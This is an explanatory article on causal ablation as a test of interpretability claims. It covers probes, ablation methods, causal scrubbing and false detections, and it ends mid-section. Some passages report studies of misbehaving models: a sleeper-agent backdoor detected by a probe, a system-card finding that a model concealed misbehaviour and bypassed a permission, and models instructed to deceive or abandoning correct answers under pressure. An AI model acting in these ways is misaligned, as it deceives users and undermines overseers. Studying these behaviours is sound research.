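# Causal ablation as a test of interpretability claims: false detections, thresholds and coverage across models

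## Readable information and used information in a language model

Causal ablation is a test for claims about what goes on inside a neural network. A researcher removes one part of the network's internal computation while the network runs, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use the test in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A typical claim is that some part of a language model encodes whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. It is often fairly easy to find a pattern of numbers that correlates with truth or refusal, but harder to show that the model uses the pattern. Researchers use ablation to test whether it does.

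### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In simplified notation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer ℓ as

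h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two blocks. Follow the equation back to the first layer and the residual stream becomes a plain sum: the original token vector plus everything that every block so far has written. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring terms.) Ablation takes advantage of the sum, because a researcher can strike out one term and let the rest of the computation run on.

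An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a head's work between two pairs of weight matrices. One pair determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, by scoring how relevant each is to the current token. The other determines what the head copies from those tokens and in what form it adds the copy to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. In the standard design, the more closely the residual stream matches a neuron's input vector, the more of its output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

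A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes on a given input. Its dot product with the residual stream measures how much of the supposed concept is present. But Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which can push a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only place where the model represents refusal, or the whole of the representation.

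### Detecting a feature

A feature is whatever inside the model corresponds to a concept. The cheapest way to look for one is to compare averages. The researcher collects prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts:

u = (mean of h over prompts with the property) − (mean of h over prompts without it)

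The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose that in a toy model with two dimensions, true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) as a unit vector. A new statement whose activation is (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along that direction, which is closer to the true average of 3 than to the false average of 1.

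A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from the same kind of labelled examples. It predicts the label from w·h + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels as well as possible. The difference of means depends only on the average of each group, whereas a probe can use a small but consistent difference that hardly shows in the averages. This makes probes more sensitive but also more prone to false detections. A flexible enough nonlinear probe can succeed even on a network with random weights.

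Sparse autoencoders need no labels at all. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero. A person, or often another language model, then labels each direction based on the inputs that activate it. The sum only approximates the original vector. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so the dictionary misses part of what that layer carries.

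Each method gives every input a score, and a common measure of these scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by a thousand would not change the AUROC.

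Very high AUROC values are not rare. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction as a difference of means from a few generic prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. None of those prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. They explained that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. Such a direction is useful as an alarm, but its high score is little evidence that the model itself uses it, because many other directions would score about as well.

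### Readable without being used

A high AUROC shows that information is readable, meaning that a person with access to the activations can recover it, but not that the model itself recovers and uses it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where a language model has to fill the gap with a verb. A researcher can train one probe to read from the activations at the gap whether "boy" is singular, and another to read whether "keys" is. Grammatically, the verb must agree with "boy" alone, but if both probes do well, their accuracy does not show which noun the model uses to choose the verb.

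A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even when the model does not use that property. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. Or the property may be in the activations, left over from an earlier step, but not read by any later layer. Such leftover information is likely because whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

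In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined whether four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101) use the information that can be read from their units. For a given class of image, such as the junco (a small bird), they measured each unit's selectivity (its average activation on that class minus its average on other classes) and magnitude (its average activation overall). They sorted the units of each layer into a four-by-four grid by selectivity and magnitude, with the same number of units in each cell. Then they trained a linear probe to recognise the class from one cell's units alone. Separately, they set the same units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

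Probes did best on the cells with extreme selectivity in either direction, meaning units that respond mainly to juncos and units that respond to everything else. The damage from removing units was far more concentrated. In all four networks it peaked in the cell whose units were both the most selective and the most active, and in AlexNet and VGG16 removing units from most other cells did little damage. The units that probes picked out overlapped with the units whose removal did harm, but only weakly.

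Arithmetic probably explains part of this mismatch. A unit whose activation drops to near zero whenever a junco appears is informative to a probe, but setting it to zero on a junco picture changes little because it was already near zero. A probe can also multiply a faint signal by a large weight, while the weights in the network's next layer are fixed. The study covered only 50 image classes for AlexNet and eight for each of the other networks, and it removed groups of units, so its results are weak evidence about directions in a language model. However, the same mismatch has been found in language models.

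Tiwari and colleagues took an existing probe that reads whether a statement is true, and instructed Gemma to answer deceptively about 1,600 factual statements. They ranked the directions in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary twice, once by how closely each lines up with the probe's weights and once by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Of the top 200 on each list, 22 appeared on both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing directions that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model's answers remained well-formed throughout.

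That comparison is somewhat biased towards its result, because the shared directions had to rank high on the model's sensitivity before they were removed. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked directions on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe's own list still reached at least six times the random rate, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to what moved the answer. Also considering how active a direction is, the factor that had mattered in the image networks, gave a better guide. Removing sixteen directions chosen by alignment alone flipped 6.1% of answers, while removing sixteen chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%.

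Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to where in the network the information is used. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, in every pretrained model it studied, the layer where the probe was most accurate was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction harmed performance most.

### Internal evidence in safety assessments

This gap matters outside research because AI companies cite evidence from inside their models when they assess them. Anthropic's system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany its models, include conclusions based on readings of activations. One was that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior", and another was that a model regarded its bypass of a permission as legitimate. The second conclusion reassures a reader only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it thought this illegitimate, which is a claim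 about what caused the model's behavior as well as about its state of mind.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help identify the causes of its behaviour. They collected odd behaviours from open models, edited the prompts, and counted how often each behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. In the baseline condition it received only the transcript. In the other conditions it could also query one of the tools: a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about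 activations, or a "natural-language autoencoder" that describes them in prose.

The tools did not help. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the transcript alone gave an AUROC of 0.814, and the three tools gave between 0.808 and 0.812. GPT-5.5 did no better with them in the same role, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why and found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal connection in three of 479 cases in which an edit changed the behaviour.

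This result is too narrow to judge interpretability in general. The behaviours were mostly simple, and a good reader could often guess their causes from the transcript. Similar tools had also helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted secrets. In this test, the predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions on the model's internals because these would have come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. The test therefore did not evaluate ablation, and if anything it strengthens the case for it. In the accompanying blog post, they conclude that causal claims based on the output of such tools are only suggestive evidence, and that researchers should ideally verify them by modifying the prompt or the activations.

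Many interpretability researchers already detect a candidate component first and then ablate it. They find a direction, neuron or head whose score separates two kinds of input, then run the model again without it, for example by projecting the direction out of the residual stream, and compare the model's behaviour in the two runs. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a probe as a source of hypotheses. *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims to distinguish the conclusions that each step supports. Observation establishes that an internal component and a behaviour are associated. An ablation supports a claim about the average effect of the removal on a particular measure of behaviour over a particular set of prompts.

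## What an ablation removes and what its effect can show

Because the later layers of a network operate on vectors of a fixed length, a researcher who ablates a component has to replace the removed value with another one. The measured effect depends partly on the replacement, so two researchers can ablate the same attention head on the same prompts and reach different conclusions about whether it matters.

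### What replaces the removed value

An ablation replaces the value A(x) that a component computes on input x. Li and Janson (2024) compare the common replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and add their own, optimal ablation.

| Form | A(x) becomes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Zero is a neutral value for the later layers |
| Mean ablation | the average of A over a dataset | The average is neutral, and the part of A that never varies is not under test |
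| Resampling | A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | A value from the wrong input does no harm of its own |
| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | The best constant stands for missing information and does not open a new route to the answer |

None of these replacements carries any information about x. They differ in what else they do to the network.

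Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, a value it never takes. Mean ablation sets it to 10, and resampling sets it to 9, 10 or 11 at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the constant 10 as an offset, zero ablation will harm the model's performance even when the variation around 10 is useless.

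*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status for most components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Mean ablation preserves information that is constant across the dataset. If every prompt is Python code, a component that indicates "this is Python" has nearly the same output on all of them, so mean ablation leaves that information in place. This is useful for studying how the model distinguishes one Python prompt from another, but misleading if the goal is to find everything the model needs. Mean ablation can also give later layers a value they may never have received in training. For example, a component that always outputs either −1 or +1 can have a mean near 0.

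Resampling replaces a component's output with its output on another input chosen at random, which avoids values the component could never produce. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling on the grounds that researchers usually want to claim that a component's output carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the component could be deleted without consequence. Resampling tests that claim directly, because the replacement value has all the usual properties of the component's output except its connection to the present input.

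But a value from another input does carry information about that other input. In a small example from Li and Janson, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the sensible output is 50:50, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete certainty, and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson call the effect of missing information "deletion" and the effect of misleading information "spoofing". An ablation score normally includes some of each, but only deletion measures the component's importance.

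Researchers can reduce spoofing by choosing the other input carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying an activation from one run into the other changes the landmark but not the language or sentence type. This technique, activation patching, gives precise results where such pairs exist. However, each task needs a new set of pairs, and a pair about landmarks will not reveal components that handle what the two prompts share.

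### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own proposal is to search for the least harmful constant. They define

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two. There is no formula for a\*, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The remaining average loss is the component's importance. They prove that no replacement independent of the input, random or constant, can give a lower one. It follows that whenever zero ablation, say, does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess is spoofing.

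The excess was large in their main experiment. They tested GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to ___", where the model has to supply "John". They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

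Optimal ablation gives a lower loss by construction, so the lower loss can't by itself show that the method ranks components better. A comparison with counterfactual ablation, in which the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names, is better evidence. Optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to the counterfactual one, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is itself trustworthy, and the comparison covers only one task in one small model.

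The choice of ablation method also affects claims about circuits, the small subnetworks proposed to explain a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson reached a loss 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation for circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. A circuit can therefore look incomplete because of the values the researcher substituted in the rest of the network.

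Optimal ablation is also biased, towards finding that components don't matter. It measures the best the model could do without the component's information, and Li and Janson concede that the fitted constant may activate a mechanism that the intact model did not use for the task. They speculate that models have little room for such mechanisms. The method also takes more compute, because it requires a separate training run for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation with up to 1,000 training steps.

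### When zero and mean ablation disagree

For many components, it hardly matters whether an ablation replaces activations with zero or with their mean, because the mean is already close to zero, which can be checked in advance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical sentences from seven language models, once with each method, and correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose average activations are very close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. GPT-2's average activations are often well away from zero.

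Zero and mean ablation also gave similar results for whole attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image networks, zeroing units did significantly less damage than replacing their activations with the mean. The likely reason is that many units in those networks output exactly zero on a large share of images, so zero is a typical value for them, unlike the mean.

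In other cases the two methods find the largest effect in different heads. An independent researcher looked for the attention head behind one sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B, a feature that responds when a phrase repeats. Under zero ablation, removing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, and removing head 6 cut it by 12%. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the activation by 7%. The largest effect came from removing head 2, which raised the activation by 14% but had almost no effect under zero ablation. This is one feature in one layer, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But a researcher who used only zero ablation would have reported a connection between head 3 and the feature that mean ablation does not support.

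The two measurements may disagree because head 3's constant output matters to the feature while its variation from prompt to prompt does not. If so, both are correct, but they measure different effects, and it would be a mistake to choose between them by which gives the clearer contrast. *Thinking Sparks!* comes close to doing this. In preliminary tests, mean ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 both for a set of "reasoning heads" and for a comparison set. The study then relied on zero ablation, which separated the groups better, although the lack of contrast under mean ablation may have been the correct result. The study does limit its conclusion to necessity under complete removal.

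### Removing a single direction

Directional ablation leaves every component in place and takes one direction out of the residual stream. If h is the activation vector and r is a unit vector, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The formula subtracts exactly as much of r as h contains. Afterwards h′·r = 0, and everything perpendicular to r is as it was.

In the toy model from the previous section, true statements average (3, 1), false ones average (1, 1), and r = (1, 0). A new statement at h = (2.5, 4) has h·r = 2.5, so ablating r gives h′ = (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

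The result looks neutral, but 0 is lower than the false average of 1. If a later layer treats anything under 2 as false, this ablation has made every statement look false, which is quite different from removing the information. Mean-preserving directional ablation fixes this by subtracting only the deviation from the average activation m:

h′ = h − ((h − m)·r)r

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean is m = (2, 1). Then (h − m)·r = 0.5, and h′ = (2.5, 4) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2, 4). Every statement now has a component of 2 along r, midway between the groups. The plain formula applies zero ablation to a direction, and the mean-preserving formula applies mean ablation, so each has the strengths and weaknesses of the method it applies. Li and Janson use the mean-preserving formula in some of their tests.

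Ablating r also slightly changes the perpendicular part that the next layer receives, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it. In the example, h has length 4.72 and (0, 4) has length 4. If the network rescales both to length 1, the second coordinate is 0.85 without the ablation and 1.00 with it, even though the ablation itself only changed the first coordinate. The mean-preserving result (2, 4) distorts the second coordinate less, rescaling it to 0.89. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the distortion is usually slight, but it can be large when much of the vector's length lies along r.

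*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) tested whether the rescaling could explain an ablation's effect. Removing a layer's average direction caused many normally quiet neurons to fire. The study then moved the removed amount onto a random direction, which kept the vector's length the same. The neurons fired almost exactly as they had after the simple removal, so the rescaling was not the cause.

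### One layer or every layer

Projecting r out at layer 10 removes it only at that layer. A later block may add a component along r, and an attention head may copy the information from another token position. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) works out the algebra for models in training, where later blocks can learn to rebuild what a projection removed, and concludes that lasting removal requires a projection at every later point in the stream. After training, later blocks can no longer learn to do this, but they may already compute the same information from other inputs.

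The usual remedy is to apply the projection at every layer and token position. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this version standard. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for an unwanted response mode, "derailing", at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 of 50 in the other. The directions from the two halves were similar (cosine similarity 0.82).

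Ablating r at one layer tests whether the model needs the information at that point, given everything it can still compute afterwards. Ablating r at every layer tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without ever using r. It is harder for the model to compensate for the second ablation, but that ablation doesn't show where r has its effect. It also assumes that r means the same thing throughout the network. A direction fitted at layer 40 might carry something unrelated at layer 5, and the ablation removes that as well. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, every response was worded differently after the ablation, including those whose classification didn't change.

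### Causal scrubbing

Removing a component tests whether it matters to a behaviour. An explanation of the behaviour usually includes two further claims, that each component matters because it computes a certain thing and that nothing else matters. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test all of these claims together.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a small diagram of computations and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose the network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the answers, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should work equally well on (8, 0, 4), and vice versa, because both inputs begin with a number above 3. C's activation can come from any input.

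The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each step it picks a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, takes the activation from that input, and repeats the process for whatever feeds into that activation. A single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Redwood Research expresses the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels.

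On a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the claim that three particular heads pass the important information to the output recovered 93% of performance. Adding claims about what those heads compute, and from what, lowered this to 72%. On a two-layer language model, Redwood Research tested the textbook account of induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. That account recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers allowed for several further paths, including one that matches three consecutive tokens instead of one. An ordinary ablation of the induction heads would have confirmed that they mattered, but would not have shown that the account of how they worked was so incomplete.

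Interpreting a high score requires knowing how much the hypothesis rules out. The claim that "the whole network matters", for example, permits no swaps and so scores 100%. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples of false hypotheses that pass because the swaps improve the model on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, no swap can separate them, so a hypothesis that mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other also passes.

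### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant causes

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears whenever the component is active, even with the other candidates switched off. Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary. To test sufficiency, a researcher either restores one component in a run where the behaviour is absent or removes everything except the proposed circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) uses the second method on a model of protein sequences, setting every component outside the circuit to zero and checking whether the behaviour remains.

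Two small circuits, an OR gate and an AND gate, show why the tests can give different results. In both, components A and B are active and the output is 1. Either component alone is enough to produce that output in the OR gate, while the AND gate requires both.

| Intervention | Output of A OR B | Output of A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
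| Remove both, then restore A | 1 | 0 |

Removing one part at a time identifies both parts of the AND gate and neither part of the OR gate. Restoring one part at a time does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to argue that removal and restoration are separate experiments, and that researchers should choose between them based on the structure they expect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) observes that most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on removal, and so cannot fully recover OR gates.

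The OR gate is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each enough to produce it. Mueller traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation, which goes back to David Hume and was made precise by David Lewis in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. The OR gate's output therefore depends on neither A nor B, although between them they produce it. Lewis held that causal dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. Finding no effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

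Removing components in groups helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude more broadly that if the effect of removing A depends on whether B is present, importance is not a property of A alone. Real networks are seldom as clean as either gate, and a backup component often makes up for only part of the loss, so some effect remains visible.

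Causal dependence does not always carry through a chain. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Likewise, in a network, ablating head A may change head B, and ablating head B may change the answer, while ablating A leaves the answer unchanged. Two successful ablations along a path therefore do not show that information flows along the whole path.

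### The premises behind the inference

The step from "the behaviour changed after the ablation" or "it did not change" to a claim about the component rests on four premises:

1. The intervention removed the target.
2. It disturbed little else.
3. Nothing compensated for the loss.
4. The measure could have moved.

They don't matter equally for every result. When the behaviour changes, the conclusion depends mostly on the first two, because compensation and an insensitive measure would only have made the change smaller. When the behaviour doesn't change, the conclusion depends on the first, third and fourth, and damage to other parts is rarely a concern.

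The first premise can fail because of a programming mistake. An attention layer computes its heads separately and then mixes their outputs with a matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing a head before the mixing with zeroing the corresponding channels afterwards, which is easy to code but removes part of every head's output. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. The fourth premise fails when a model already scores near the minimum. If it answers 2% of questions correctly before the ablation, accuracy can hardly fall.

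The first and second premises are hard to satisfy together. Removing ten directions is more likely than removing one to eliminate a concept, but it is also more likely to remove something else. Canby and colleagues studied this conflict as one between completeness and selectivity.

Researchers rarely state these premises. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, in a 2026 paper also called *Position* (not the one on Pearl's hierarchy), examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, to support a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the score to support it. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such sections, but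 its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would not appear.

### From correlation to mechanism

Pearl's hierarchy, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability in their *Position* paper, has a third level above association and intervention. It is the counterfactual: on this particular occasion, would the output have been different if the component had been? Evidence from one level does not establish claims at the next. Claims about components can be arranged along the same lines:

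| Claim about a component | Evidence it needs | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable from it | A probe or score that separates the cases | Association |
| Removing it changes the behaviour on average | An ablation on a set of prompts | Intervention |
| It is enough to produce the behaviour | Restoring it alone, or removing everything else | Intervention |
| On this prompt, the output would have been different without it | The same prompt with and without it, and a statement of what stays fixed | Counterfactual |
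| It is the mechanism | Necessity, sufficiency, an account of the steps, and tests that exclude rival accounts | More than any single ablation |

Papers often describe their results in terms from further down the table than their experiments justify. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. These are possible overstatements, because many of the judgments depend on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely. One of the most common patterns was claiming that activation patching had found "the" circuit, when another circuit might have worked as well.

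A researcher can check a counterfactual claim about a neural network, such as "with this head set to its mean, the model would have answered Paris", by running the same prompt twice with the same random seed, once with the head intact and once with it set to its mean. In medicine, by contrast, nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Mueller makes the related point that a network is a complete causal graph, with no hidden variables outside it. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present, which may seem too strict for neural networks.

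The same difficulty arises with claims about a concept, such as "the model would have answered differently if it had not represented the statement as true". This claim does not specify which activation replaces the original. In the toy example, 0 and 2 were both candidates for "no information about truth", and a later layer with a threshold between them would respond differently to each. Rerunning the prompt shows the effect of each replacement, but not which one counts as the absence of the concept.

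## How a search finds features that are not there

A researcher can only ablate a direction that a search has already found, and a search often returns directions of no interest. A false detection is a reported feature that is noise, an artefact of the measurement, or something real with the wrong label. For example, a direction reported as "the model is about to give in to the user" is a false detection if it only fits chance patterns in fifty examples, or if it tracks how hard the question was instead.

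| Source of the false detection | What the search has found | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Accidents of the examples used to build the direction | Score the direction on new examples |
| Many comparisons | The luckiest of many noisy candidates | Raise the bar with the number of candidates |
| Confounded contrast | A real difference between the two groups, but not the intended one | Match the groups on everything else |
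| Structure that any network has | A property of the input or the architecture | Repeat the search on a network with random weights |

More data reduces overfitting but does not remove a confound. It can make a confounded result look more convincing, because the search then estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

### Fifty-two episodes and 1,536 dimensions

Chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They asked each model trivia questions, objected to each answer in four separate conversations, each with a different scripted line, and let the model answer again. One line expressed plain doubt, and the others appealed to expertise, to the user's feelings or to what other people thought.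 When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama in 43.1%. The candidate direction was the difference between the mean residual-stream activations for these "flips" and for "holds", in which the model kept its answer, taken at the last token before the second answer.

In a pilot with Qwen, Aamir and Bin Adil had 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions. The direction separated these 52 episodes with an AUROC of 0.814, high enough to make ablation seem worthwhile. However, the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which is suspicious because the early layers have done little of the model's processing. When they left out one question at a time, fitted the direction on the rest and scored the missing question, the AUROC on the same 52 episodes fell to 0.53, about as good as guessing.

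The first score was so high because each episode had helped to build the direction that then scored it. The size of this effect is easy to work out for pure noise. Take n examples, label half of them "flip" and half "hold" at random, and give each one d independent coordinates with variance 1. Let u be the flip average minus the hold average. An example x from the flip group makes up 2/n of the flip average, so its score x·u includes the term (2/n)(x·x), which is about 2d/n. For an example from the hold group, the same term is about −2d/n. Everything else in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 2√(d/n). The distance between the groups, in standard deviations, is therefore

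(4d/n) / (2√(d/n)) = 2√(d/n)

although there is nothing to find. Qwen's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so with 52 episodes d/n is about 30 and the groups lie about 11 standard deviations apart. That would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Real activations vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions, which probably explains why the pilot gave 0.81 instead. A new example has made no contribution to u, so for new examples the expected distance is zero.

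A trained linear probe overfits even more easily. When there are more dimensions than examples, it can normally fit any labelling of the examples perfectly, including a random one.

The formula also implies that the artefact should shrink as n grows, and it did. When the sample grew from 52 episodes to 355, the AUROC on the fitting data fell from 0.79 to 0.62 at the selected layer. At full size, the best AUROC on held-out questions was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, where the score on the fitting data had been 0.708. The method was not at fault, since Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to separate prompts with an objection from prompts without one, with a held-out AUROC of 1.000 in both models.

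The researchers held out whole questions because episodes about the same question share most of their text. If three of the four episodes about a question are in the fitting data, the fourth contains little new text. Someone who held out single episodes would therefore still have overestimated how well the direction works.

The negative result applies to one token position, one way of fitting a direction and two very small models. The same researchers found stronger directions in larger models in a follow-up on eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026).

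### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, they had bought the salmon at a fish market and scanned it an hour later. A standard analysis of the time identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the task.

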